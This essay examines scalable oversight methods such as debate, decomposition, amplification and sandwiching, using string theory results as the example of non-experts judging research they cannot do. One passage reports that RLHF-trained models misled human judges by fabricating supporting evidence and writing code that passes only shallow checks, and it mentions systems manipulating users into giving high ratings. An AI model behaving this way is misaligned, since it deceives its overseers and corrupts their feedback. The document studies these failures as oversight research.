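# Limits of debate and decomposition for judging superhuman research, such as new string theory results

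## The problem of judging work that the judge could not have done

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. Ordinary supervision depends on a supervisor who can tell good work from bad, but AI systems now write mathematics and theoretical physics that few people can check. Much of the attention has gone to decomposition, which splits a hard judgment into small ones, and debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge.

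String theory is a severe test for both debate and decomposition. It describes elementary particles as vibrations of tiny strings and is one of the main attempts at a quantum theory of gravity. Its research papers are close to unreadable without years of graduate training. Suppose that an AI system writes a forty-page paper claiming a new result in this field, with an abstract, derivations, and references in the right places. The person judging it might be an editor deciding whether a journal accepts the paper, or a paid rater whose verdict becomes the system's reward, the number that training pushes the system to increase. Suppose also that this person is a non-expert judge, someone capable, perhaps a chemist or a lawyer, who has no training in string theory.

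Some tasks can be scored without a judge's opinion. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. Its training never depended on their opinion, because every game ends in a win or a loss. A string theory paper has no such score, and experiments can currently test few of the theory's claims, so evaluating the paper has to rely on a judge's opinion.

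### What training on approval rewards

The usual way to train a language model on opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human ratings of the model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model so that it scores well with the second. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that are easy to run together:

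- R\*, the thing the developers want, here whether the result in the paper is correct;
- R^human, whether the human judge approves of the paper;
- R^train, the score from the cheap automatic stand-in for the judge.

Training raises R^train and will often raise R^human as well, since the stand-in learned from human ratings and shares their weaknesses. But R\* enters the procedure only through the judge. It rises with the other two if the judge can tell a correct paper from an incorrect one, but otherwise it may not.

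If a wrong sign in an appendix ruins the string theory paper's result, correcting the sign doesn't change the chemist's rating, but a more confident introduction raises it. Over many thousands of rated papers, training strengthens whatever habits raise ratings, so it reinforces writing confident introductions but not correcting such errors. The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* makes the same point about wages. An expert whose pay depends on how good an answer looks to a non-expert has an incentive to be as persuasive as possible, which only sometimes goes along with quality.

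A model can mislead a judge without anyone, including the model, intending it. Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), observe that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that humans call best. It could then give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are not obvious.

Wrongly accepting a paper also does more damage in training than in publishing, where the result is one bad paper. A developer who trains on such mistakes gets a system that specialises in writing papers of that kind, and the judge who accepted the first is no better equipped to catch the next.

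Wen and colleagues looked for this effect under fairly standard training, with no instruction to mislead. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a puzzle. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the experimenters could check people's judgments against them. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program.

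After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on programming, but correctness barely changed. With one of the reading reward models, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The trained models learned to pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the few simple tests a human checker tends to try but failed others. A detection method that reads a model's internal activations did no better than chance here, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

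The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, and the size of the effect may be different for current ones. The judges could read the passage and could program, but they lacked time. The chemist would need more than extra time to judge a string theory paper, so the experiment probably understates how hard that would be, though it doesn't show by how much.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) treats this problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Its example is user satisfaction, which is easy to record and tracks long-term benefit fairly well until a system starts to maximise it. The system may then keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

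### Scalable oversight and its methods

If a judge cannot evaluate the work unaided, the obvious remedy is to provide help. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the ability to supply reliable supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that keeps working after models reach broadly human-level performance. Most of the help will have to come from AI systems, which the judge has no independent reason to trust either. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that success would very likely mean finding ways to get trustworthy information out of untrustworthy models.

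In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a language model that writes a code base too large for a person to search for subtle bugs. A second model points to one line and gives an input that makes it fail. The person still has to check the claim, but checking one line is far less work than searching all of them. Whether checking is also easier than producing in research is disputed.

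Decomposition extends the idea by splitting a question into smaller ones. People or AIs answer these separately, and someone combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues proposed it for tasks "beyond human scale", which no single person can perform or judge. Their main example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. The choice splits into questions about usefulness, cost and risk. Cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and maintenance splits again, until someone only has to look up what a comparable line costs to run. A question at the bottom, small enough to judge directly, is called a leaf. In the string theory paper, a leaf might ask whether one line of algebra follows from the line above it. The 2018 proposal, iterated amplification, also uses decomposition to train an AI. A person splits a question, copies of the current AI answer the parts,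 and the person combines their answers. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer in one step, which makes it a better helper in the next round.

Debate is a protocol in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates it with a choice of holiday. One AI recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first AI points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to know about the delay or the expedited service beforehand, because each debater had a reason to bring up what the other left out. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the paper calls the truth of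 this claim an empirical matter. People already use an informal version of debate. During Leike's talk, an audience member said that physicists constantly tell him things about quantum gravity that he does not really understand, and that he has learned to get two of them to argue with each other.

Finding out whether the second AI contributes anything requires a comparison with consultancy, in which a single AI, which may be wrong or dishonest, advises the judge. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes consultancy as the stand-in for RLHF. In the experiments he reports, the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time and for the wrong one the other half, so a judge who always believes it will be right 50% of the time. For the string theory paper, one fluent assistant would assure the chemist that the appendix is fine and answer every question about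 it, with no second AI to object.

These methods are also hard to test, because if nobody can judge the work, nobody can say whether an aided judge got it right. Cotra's answer was sandwiching, an experiment in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts grade the outcome. In one of her examples, which is close to the case here, experts in a field such as physics first train a model to answer long questions in their field. People who know very little about the subject then try to match that result by some other process, such as asking models to explain technical terms or dividing the problem among many people. The experts must take no part in this process until the end, and Cotra stressed in the discussion under her post that none of their data should be used in the training.

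Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a research design with an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced it performs well. In the outer loop, the experts check the results, and the researchers revise the method and start again. The aim is a method that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, because there will be no outer loop in real use. Their first trial used the answer keys of two existing tests in place of the experts. People who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than they had done unaided.

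That trial also showed that non-experts are surprisingly hard to find. On an exam covering many specialised subjects, one of the five participants scored 84% without help, against 57% for the other four, and beat the model's best result. The researchers excluded that person from the analysis because someone who already knows the answers cannot stand in for a non-expert.

### Information gap and expertise gap

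Experiments of this sort need a judge who is worse off than the AI, and there are two quite different ways to arrange that.

One way to test debate with a judge less capable than the debaters is to hide information from the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018, when no model could outthink a person at most tasks. The debaters get a source that the judge cannot see, so their advantage is knowing more rather than thinking better. In the common version, which Michael describes, the source is a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters can read and quote from it, while the judge has only the question. This creates an information gap, in which the judge lacks facts or a text that the debaters have, but could understand them if shown. A tight time limit has much the same effect. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read,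 so only the time limit kept them from finding the answer.

The other way is to pick a judge who does not know the subject. The post *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which people with no programming experience had to say which of two outputs a function would produce on a given input, while language models argued over the answer. The judges' difficulty was in reading the code, and no extra document would have removed it. The organisers chose this set-up to imitate AI systems that understand things even human experts do not, and dropped the project in that form after two pilots. Judges in this position have an expertise gap, meaning that they lack the concepts and skills to follow the argument even when shown all of it. Irving and colleagues imagine an extreme case, which they said they expected to make readers uneasy. The debate is about a proof thousands of pages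 long, in mathematics the judge has never met and with mostly unfamiliar words. One debater says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, and the other says that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem.

A judge of the string theory paper can face either gap. A researcher in the field who receives the paper without its appendix has an information gap, which closes when the appendix arrives. The chemist's expertise gap would remain just as wide even with the paper, the appendix and every work the paper cites, because only years of studying string theory would close it. Debaters can fill an information gap by quoting the right line. It is much less clear what they could quote to fill an expertise gap, so debate's success when a story is hidden from the judge is weak evidence that it would work for a paper the judge has in full but cannot follow.

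Experimenters are still tempted to use hidden texts and time limits because they are cheap. One reader of Cotra's post recommended taking people who could solve the task, then giving them too little time or withholding some of the facts.

### The two questions

The first question is whether a crowd of non-expert judges can use decomposition, debate or both to tell a sound string theory result from an unsound one. Christiano and colleagues were hopeful because organisations often achieve far more than any of their members could alone. Another reader of Cotra's post drew the opposite lesson from contracts. A business owner who doesn't know the law has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't know what the contract should achieve. Even after centuries of practice with this arrangement, an owner who knows the law still usually gets a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together.

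Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model at the task, and Leike lists its dependence on trusted experts as a limitation. No such experts would exist for superhuman research, meaning research that no human could have produced in practice and that experts may be unable to follow in full. Cotra thought that a technique that had worked for non-experts across several fields and levels of ability had a good chance of still working once models passed the best humans. Michael describes the same hope, that a protocol's success in raising non-experts to expert level would be evidence that experts using it could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Both hopes assume that an expert judging superhuman work is in roughly the same position as a non-expert judging expert work. The expert may have advantages that the non-expert lacks, such as a sense of which results are plausible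 and a stock of known cases to test them against, but these may help little if the argument relies on concepts that no human has learned.

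## What has to be checked in a string theory result

The chemist could check more of some string theory papers than others. The last steps of a 1984 result on anomalies are school arithmetic. Mathematicians could test a 1991 prediction about curves with their own calculation. Experts have argued for two decades about whether string theory allows a universe with positive vacuum energy, as ours appears to have.

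String theory describes particles such as electrons as strings, whereas ordinary particle physics treats them as points with no size. In Clearer Thinking's *Is string theory BS or the most promising theory in physics?* (2026), the string theorist Christian Ferko says physicists first proposed the theory to describe particles such as protons and neutrons, which turned out to be a mistake. Later they noticed that it automatically contains a graviton, the particle that would carry gravity. The usual way of combining quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity works only at low energies. At high energies it gives infinite answers, which string theory avoids. Ferko calls this a success of mathematical consistency and says it is still an open question whether the theory describes our world.

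Many results in the field are therefore claims that some set of ingredients is consistent. Such a claim can be wrong without contradicting any measurement.

### Anomaly cancellation

A symmetry is a change that leaves a theory's predictions the same. Quantum effects sometimes break a symmetry that the theory would have without them, and this is called an anomaly. In *Anomaly Cancellation*, Schwarz (2001) distinguishes harmless anomalies from fatal ones. Harmless anomalies help with some calculations, such as how fast the neutral pion, a particle, decays into two photons. Fatal anomalies break a gauge symmetry, the kind on which theories of forces are built, and make the quantum theory inconsistent. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles, avoids this inconsistency only because two sets of anomalies cancel. Schwarz notes in *From Hadrons to Gravitons via Strings* (2024)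 that a version with quarks but no leptons (electrons and their relatives) would be inconsistent.

In the early 1980s, anomalies seemed to rule out string theories that distinguish left from right, as nature does. Michael Green and John Schwarz worked on the problem on and off for almost two years. Schwarz recalls in *The Early Years of String Theory* (2007) that the breakthrough came at a workshop in Aspen in August 1984. He told Green before a seminar that two contributions to the anomaly might cancel for some gauge group, and when the seminar ended Green said "SO(32)". A theory's gauge group determines which force-carrying particles it has, and the group's dimension is the number of those particles.

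The cancellation works as follows.

1. Physicists add up the anomaly from every particle that distinguishes left from right. In ten dimensions, the number that this kind of string theory needs, the anomaly comes from processes in which six force carriers or gravitons attach to a loop. The total is therefore a sum of sixth-order terms in two quantities, F for the force fields and R for the curvature of spacetime.
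2. No gauge group makes this total zero. Green and Schwarz instead added a further term to the theory, built from a field called B that was already in it. The new term breaks the symmetry too, and under the right conditions it does so by exactly the opposite amount.
3. The right conditions are that the total splits into a product of two factors, one of second order and one of fourth. Two of its terms, tr R⁶ and Tr F⁶, stand in the way. (The symbols tr and Tr stand for two kinds of sum, explained below.) The first has to disappear, and the second has to break up into products.

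The condition on tr R⁶ can be checked by counting particles. *Lectures on Anomalies* (Bilal, 2008) uses a formula in which the gravitino, the graviton's partner, contributes −495. The dilatino contributes −1 because it has the opposite handedness, and each force carrier has a partner that contributes +1. The total is the dimension of the gauge group minus 496. This sum must be zero, so the group must have dimension 496.

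SO(32), the group of rotations in 32 dimensions, has dimension 496. The dimension is the number of basic rotations, each of which turns one axis towards another. There is one for every pair of axes, and 32 axes form 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs.

The condition on Tr F⁶ has no visible connection with this counting. For rotations in n dimensions, Bilal gives the identity

Tr F⁶ = (n − 32) tr F⁶ + 15 tr F² tr F⁴.

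The last term is already a product and does no harm. The one before it disappears only if n = 32.

Bilal states the identity without proof, but a patient layperson can test it. For this purpose F is a list of n numbers in pairs of opposite sign, and tr F⁶ is the sum of their sixth powers. To get Tr F⁶, with a capital T, one adds every two different entries, raises each result to the sixth power, and sums. With n = 4 and the list 1, −1, 2, −2, the six pairs add up to 0, 3, −1, 1, −3 and 0, and the sum of their sixth powers is 1,460. For the same list, tr F² is 10, tr F⁴ is 34 and tr F⁶ is 130, so the formula gives (4 − 32) × 130 + 15 × 10 × 34, which is also 1,460. The general proof takes a few lines, starting from a formula in Schwarz's 2001 talk. The 32 is half of 2⁶ and comes from removing the cases in which an entry is paired with itself.

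So two unrelated conditions both give 32. This is real evidence that nobody has made a mistake, and a non-expert can appreciate it. The group of rotations in 32 dimensions has the required dimension, 496, while 31 would give 465 and 33 would give 528. If someone had got the handedness of the dilatino wrong, the required dimension would have been 494, and no rotation group has that dimension.

A second group also passes. E8 is an exceptional group, one that belongs to no infinite family, and it has dimension 248. Two copies of it, written E8 × E8, give 248 + 248 = 496. But the total splits only if the coefficients match as well:

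Tr F⁶ = Tr F² Tr F⁴ / 48 − (Tr F²)³ / 14,400.

*Remarks Concerning the E8 x E8 and D16 String Theories* (Thierry-Mieg, 1984) gives a list of 496 numbers that belongs to both groups (D16 is another name for SO(32)). The list consists of one 2, one −2, fifty-six 1s, fifty-six −1s and 382 zeros. The squares add up to 120, the fourth powers to 144 and the sixth powers to 240. Putting these sums into the condition gives 360 − 120, which is 240 as required. The chemist can confirm all these numbers, but would have to take on trust the theorems about the group that explain why a single list is enough to settle the matter for E8.

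| Step | What has to hold | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of SO(32) | 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 | A layperson |
| Dimension of E8 × E8 | 248 + 248 = 496 | A layperson, after looking up 248 |
| Sixth-order identity | The coefficient is n − 32 | A layperson for any given list; in general, someone comfortable with algebra |
| Matching coefficients | 360 − 120 = 240 | A layperson for one list; an expert for the whole group |
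| Particle content | One gravitino, one dilatino of opposite handedness, one partner for each force carrier | An expert |
| Anomaly formula | The gravitino contributes −495, and the other coefficients are right | An expert |
| Cancelling term | The theory's other symmetries allow it | An expert |

The steps a layperson can check come at the end of the argument and use the results of steps that need an expert. For example, anyone can subtract 1 from −495, but the −495 comes from a calculation by Luis Alvarez-Gaumé and Edward Witten.

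Experts made a mistake about the last row of the table. The group U(1) has a single force carrier, like the photon of electromagnetism, so 496 copies of it, written U(1)^496, also have dimension 496, as does E8 × U(1)^248. Both groups satisfy the matching condition. For U(1)^496, both sides of the condition are zero because the partners of photon-like particles carry no charge, so all the sums over them vanish.

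Thierry-Mieg missed these two groups and wrote that SO(32) and E8 × E8 were the only solutions. By 1987 Green, Schwarz and Witten had noted them in a standard textbook. Elias Kiritsis's 1997 lectures, *Introduction to Superstring Theory*, include an exercise in checking that both are free of anomalies. In 2005 Cumrun Vafa wrote in *The String Landscape and the Swampland* that it was hard to believe such theories existed, but that he had no proof they didn't. *Populating the swampland* (Fiol, 2008) added evidence against them, but no proof.

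*String universality in ten dimensions* (Adams, DeWolfe and Taylor, 2010) gave the proof. Photon-like force carriers produce no anomaly themselves, but supersymmetry, the symmetry that pairs each particle with a partner, requires the field B to change whenever their gauge symmetry acts. Cancelling the gravitational anomaly requires an extra term built from B. Because B changes, that term breaks the gauge symmetry and nothing compensates, so the theory can't keep both the gauge symmetry and the symmetry of spacetime.

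So for more than twenty years two theories had passed every numerical test and were still wrong, and more arithmetic would not have exposed the error. Someone had to know enough to ask whether the cancelling term is compatible with supersymmetry and the gauge symmetry at once. The correction still hasn't reached everyone. *TASI Lectures on Supergravity and String Vacua in Various Dimensions* (2011), from the year after the proof, explains why the two groups fail, but *Anomalies and the Green-Schwarz Mechanism* (2022) again concludes that the mechanism works for four groups, including these two. A non-expert who looked the matter up could easily find the wrong answer.

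The expert formulas can also contain errors. Adams and colleagues thank Yuji Tachikawa for finding wrong coefficients in the anomaly formula in an earlier version of their paper. The correction did not change their conclusion, but a layperson comparing the two versions could not have told which coefficients were right.

### Counting curves on the quintic

Six of the ten dimensions have to be curled up too small to notice, and string theorists study which shapes they could take. A standard example is the quintic threefold, the set of solutions to one equation of degree five. *Enumerative Geometry and Tree-Level Gromov-Witten Invariants* (2025) explains why it suits counting problems. Mathematicians expect a typical quintic threefold to contain a finite number of these curves for each degree, whereas some surfaces contain infinitely many curves of a given kind. Straight lines have degree 1,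 conics such as circles and ellipses have degree 2, and twisted cubics have degree 3.

Hermann Schubert found in the nineteenth century that there are 2,875 lines on a general quintic threefold. According to *Lines on the Dwork Pencil of Quintic Threefolds* (2012), he did the calculation twice, by different methods. The number of conics is 609,250. Counting cubics is much harder, and the difficulty increases with each further degree.

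In 1991 the physicist Philip Candelas and three colleagues predicted the numbers for every degree at once. They used mirror symmetry, an idea from string theory that two quite different shapes can lead to the same physics. A hard counting problem on one shape then becomes an easier calculation on the other. For cubics they obtained 317,206,375. *Lines, conics, and all that* (2019) lists the predictions up to degree 10, where the number has thirty digits.

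Physicists had no proof that mirror symmetry was valid. By the usual account, two mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had meanwhile computed the number of cubics directly and got 2,682,549,425, which disagreed with the physicists' count. The mathematicians then found an error in their own work. David Morrison's *Mathematical Aspects of Mirror Symmetry* reports their corrected count as 317,206,375. Sheldon Katz's *Rational Curves on Calabi-Yau Threefolds* gives the same number, expresses the count as a standard geometric quantity, and notes that it agrees with the physicists' result for lines, conics and cubics. Before the correction, a sensible outsider would probably have backed the mathematicians because they had stricter standards of proof.

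The chemist could compare the two numbers without knowing any geometry. While the numbers differed, the comparison showed only that something was wrong. Once they matched, their agreement was very strong evidence because the two methods had so little in common. A mistake about mirror symmetry and a mistake in a geometric count would be unlikely to produce the same nine digits. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the sources are not independent. Several accounts of anomaly cancellation, including Schwarz's and that of Adams and colleagues, take their formula from the same paper by Alvarez-Gaumé and Witten, so they would still agree if that formula were wrong.

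The numbers of lines and conics, 2,875 and 609,250, are both multiples of 125. So is 317,206,375, but 2,682,549,425 is not, as anyone could have seen from the last three digits. This was a hint, but it would have been reckless to decide between the physicists and the mathematicians from only two earlier cases, with no reason to expect a pattern.

Even after a number is confirmed, there is some doubt about what it counts. *Lines, conics, and all that* points out that, strictly speaking, the predictions count curves on a deformed version of the quintic. For cubics the answer is the same either way, but a judge who compares only the digits would miss the distinction.

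The cubic count also gave mathematicians a reason to take the predictions for higher degrees seriously. This was possible because there was a second way to get the answer and someone was willing to use it. The chemist would first need to find out whether there is a second way to get the forty-page paper's result.

### The dispute over positive vacuum energy

The expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a small positive energy, and physicists call a spacetime with this property de Sitter space. If string theory describes our world, it should presumably allow a very long-lived state of this kind, called a metastable de Sitter vacuum. Physicists have found it very hard to construct one.

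The best-known attempt is the KKLT construction of 2003, named after Shamit Kachru, Renata Kallosh, Andrei Linde and Sandip Trivedi. The review *Dark energy from string theory* (2026) says that this approach and a related one have driven by far the most activity in the search for such a state. The construction has three stages.

1. Fields that thread the curled-up dimensions, called fluxes, fix most features of their shape.
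2. Subtler quantum effects fix their size. The result is stable, but its vacuum energy is negative.
3. Objects called anti-D3-branes add positive energy. They have to add enough to lift the total above zero, but not so much that the curled-up dimensions become unstable.

Each stage relies on approximations, and the argument is mostly about whether they all hold at the same time. Physicists call a construction "under control" when the terms left out of the calculation are too small to change the answer. According to *Supersymmetry, Supergravity and Non-Perturbative Dynamics of Gauge Theories* (2026), this requires the curled-up dimensions to be large compared with a string and the strings to interact weakly.

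In 2018 Vafa and colleagues proposed a reason for the failure to build a fully controlled example. Their de Sitter conjecture implies that no consistent theory of quantum gravity has a metastable de Sitter vacuum. The conjecture would put the KKLT vacua in the swampland, the set of theories that look consistent at low energies but cannot come from string theory. Physicists had also suspected that the two photon-like theories Adams and colleagues excluded belonged there, and a short argument settled the matter. Nobody has found an argument that settles the de Sitter question either way.

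Supporters of KKLT can now point to explicit examples. *TASI Lectures on de Sitter Vacua* (2025) carries out every stage of the construction for particular shapes and fluxes. In two of the resulting models the vacuum energy is positive, at about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ in the units of the calculation. The strength of the string interactions is 0.066 in one and 0.040 in the other. The chemist can see that the energies are above zero and that the interaction strengths are well below 1. But whether 0.066 is small enough depends on the size of the terms left out, which is in dispute, and the lectures themselves call these vacua candidates.

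The dispute was still open in October 2026. *Dark energy from string theory* credits recent work with progress towards carrying out the whole construction at once, but says that "control issues remain". *An attempt to derive the LVS from a 10d EFT perspective* (2026), which is about the related large volume scenario (LVS) construction, cites both "Candidate de Sitter vacua" and "LVS de Sitter vacua are probably in the swampland". *Realisation of de Sitter space as an excited state in string theory* (2026) cites a line of work that has found "persistent obstructions" and, as its title suggests, looks for de Sitter space in an excited state instead of a vacuum.

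Expert help would not solve the chemist's problem here, because the experts themselves disagree. Most of them would probably accept most of each other's algebra, but they disagree about which approximations can be trusted. This also limits what a sandwiching experiment could show. If non-experts concluded that KKLT works, no expert panel could mark the answer right or wrong. It could at most grade them on whether they had noticed that the question is open.

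### Four judgments

A reviewer has to check at least four things about a string theory result: whether the calculation is right, whether the assumptions are right, whether the result is new, and whether it matters. Correctness depends on the first two, and the decision to accept the paper also depends on the last two. A paper can do well on any of these and badly on the rest.

The first error in counting the cubic curves was in the mathematicians' calculation. The assumptions behind their count were sound, and everyone agreed once they had corrected the mistake. Errors of this kind are the easiest for outsiders to settle, because a second calculation can expose them.

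The calculation for U(1)^496 was right that the group has dimension 496 and that the anomaly splits into two factors. The mistake was to assume that these two properties are enough for the added term to cancel the anomaly. The de Sitter dispute is also largely about assumptions, but there the experts cannot say which ones fail. A judge who checks only that each line of a derivation follows from the one before could pass a paper that starts from a bad assumption.

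Whether a result is new depends on the record of who did what, and even the people involved may disagree about it. In his 2024 account, Schwarz says that he and Green discovered "to our surprise" that E8 × E8 also worked. Thierry-Mieg wrote in October 1984 that Green and Schwarz had overlooked this group in their original analysis and that he had pointed it out. According to the title of the preprint he cites, anomaly cancellation requires SO(32). The published version, *Anomaly cancellations in supersymmetric D = 10 gauge theory and superstring theory* (1984), names both groups in its abstract. No calculation can decide between the two accounts. A non-expert with access to drafts and dates might do fairly well on such a question, but only if the earlier result is recognisable. In the forty-page paper, a known theorem could appear in unfamiliar notation, and the chemist would not recognise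 it.

Importance is the hardest thing to judge from the paper alone. According to the same abstract, nobody had yet constructed a string theory with the group E8 × E8, so the group seemed a curiosity. Before the end of 1984, David Gross and three colleagues had constructed one, the heterotic string, and another group of researchers had used it to obtain four-dimensional theories with many realistic features. Within a few months, the calculation that singled out E8 × E8 had become far more important, though nothing in it had changed.

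Experts can also overestimate a result's importance. Physics Today's *Anomaly Cancellation Launches Superstring Bandwagon* (1985) reported that it had become hard to find a particle theory preprint that didn't open with the Green–Schwarz result. It quoted Witten as calling superstring theory "the only plausible approach to quantum gravity anyone has ever come up with". Schwarz later wrote that the field had gone from "benign neglect to unbounded euphoria" and that neither seemed warranted to him.

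A rater who gives the forty-page paper a single score has to combine all four judgments. If that score becomes a training reward, the system gets the same credit for a sound calculation based on a false assumption as for a sound result that the rater found dull. Asking for four scores would separate these cases, but it would not make the chemist any better at judging the assumptions.

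## How decomposition works and what it fails to split

The chemist could check the last lines of the anomaly argument but not the lines that led up to them. Decomposition is meant to check more of an argument by dividing it among more people, giving each a piece small enough to judge.

### The procedure

Each part of the question goes to a different person, who sees only that part, so the whole argument can be far longer than any one of them could read. Someone then combines the answers to the smallest parts, level by level, into an answer to the original question.

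*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a formal definition. Suppose that a question x splits into parts y₁ to y_q, that L(x) stands for the correct answer to x, and that M is the rule for combining answers. The tree counts as a decomposition only if, at every question above the leaves,

L(x) = M(x; y₁, …, y_q; L(y₁), …, L(y_q)).

The definition requires that correct answers to the parts always produce a correct answer to the whole. It also assumes that M is simple and that everyone agrees on it beforehand. If each question splits into q parts, a tree with d levels of splitting has q^d leaves, so ten levels of three-way splits produce 59,049. Checking them all soon becomes too much work, and debate is partly a way to avoid doing so.

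Amplification is the recursive version. Let H be a person and A₀ a weak AI, and write Amplify(H, A₀) for the person answering a question with the help of many copies of A₀. A training step called distillation then produces A₁, which imitates the team's answers. The next round uses copies of A₁, and so on:

Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

Each round adds a level to the tree. After ten rounds of three-way splits, A₁₀ imitates a tree with 59,049 leaves that nobody has written out. The person at the top deals with only three questions at a time. The scheme works only if distillation copies the team accurately and the work is of a kind that people can split.

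### Ought's experiment with film reviews

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by the research organisation Ought, tested whether people can judge an argument in separate pieces. The experiment used no machine learning. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said its purpose was to learn whether amplification, debate and related approaches are viable.

An expert, meaning someone who had read all of a review by the film critic Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. Their judgment served as the ground truth. The same expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using a few subclaims and short supporting quotes. A different expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

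Each judge saw only one step. Some got the main claim, the subclaims and the opposing quotes, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others got a single subclaim with up to 200 characters of quotes supporting it and up to 200 opposing it. At least four people judged each step. Ought then applied a weakest-link rule, under which a claim passed only if the judges thought every step was likely to be valid.

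People who saw a claim with no evidence guessed right for 20 of 51 claims. With the two-level trees, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose the cut-offs for this result after seeing the data. It used nearly the lowest estimate that anyone gave for each step, and passed the step if that estimate was above 23%. With the middle estimate and a cut-off of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. These choices affected accuracy so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

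A simpler version, with quotes attached directly to the main claim, reached 65%, and Ought could not tell whether the second level made a real difference. These results provide some evidence that people who see only one step can pick out bad steps, but no evidence that further splitting helps.

Ought also examined the mistakes, using a more moderate cut-off. In eight of the nine trees where judges accepted a false claim, they had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. None of them showed that he was excited about the politics, and he actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert couldn't point this out because objections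 had to be quotes from the review, and a quote can't show that something is missing.

Judges also rejected twelve true claims. In six of those cases, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film sound good without ever stating that it is good.

Ought's own staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited small trees. The main limitation for the chemist is that the judges lacked only information, and any of them could have understood the whole review in a few minutes. Ought hoped judges would eventually be able to spot-check arguments in fields entirely unfamiliar to them, which is much closer to what the chemist needs, but this experiment did not test this.

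### Letting an AI do the splitting

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions and let an AI split them. The questions were the ones that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had been least sure about in each of several test sets. The model divided each question into nearly nine subtasks on average and answered them all. Lay raters had to answer the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. The model then combined the answers.

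| Test set | What the questions are about | Change in accuracy with subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long texts | +25 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic knowledge | +18 points |
| FACTS Search | Facts that a search can find | +10 points |
| Three deception sets | Whether someone is being deceptive | None |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | −41.7 points |

The last row is only weak evidence of a problem for the chemist, because it rests on very few questions. The experiment used roughly the hardest tenth of each set, or about 15 questions each from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Both sets require expert knowledge, so the opposite results may be largely due to chance. Over all the test questions, the raters were right 28.4% of the time without help and, by the paper's breakdown, about 26% with subtasks. It is also unclear how independent the raters were,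 because the paper says in one place that they saw the model's proposed answers and in another that they did not.

The deception result is more informative because Xu and colleagues found out why splitting failed. When the model was given a conversation in which an AI might be misleading someone about gardening, it wrote subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Raters could therefore answer every subtask correctly without helping to determine whether the AI was being deceptive.

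### How errors add up

A forty-page derivation could easily have 1,000 lines to check. If each judgment is right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, all n judgments are right with probability pⁿ. For 100 judgments at 99% accuracy, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It is also about 37% for 1,000 judgments at 99.9%, because both cases average one mistake. At 99% accuracy, the chance of getting all 1,000 right is about 0.004%. A 90% chance of getting all 1,000 right requires each judgment to be about 99.99% reliable.

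Under Ought's weakest-link rule, most of these mistakes lead to wrong rejections. Suppose a paper has 100 leaves and judges are right 99% of the time, whether a step is good or bad. A sound paper passes only if no judge objects, which happens 37% of the time. A paper with one false step passes only if the judge of that step misses the error and no other judge objects, which happens about 0.4% of the time. If the rule tolerates one objection, 74% of sound papers pass, but so do 37% of papers with one false step.

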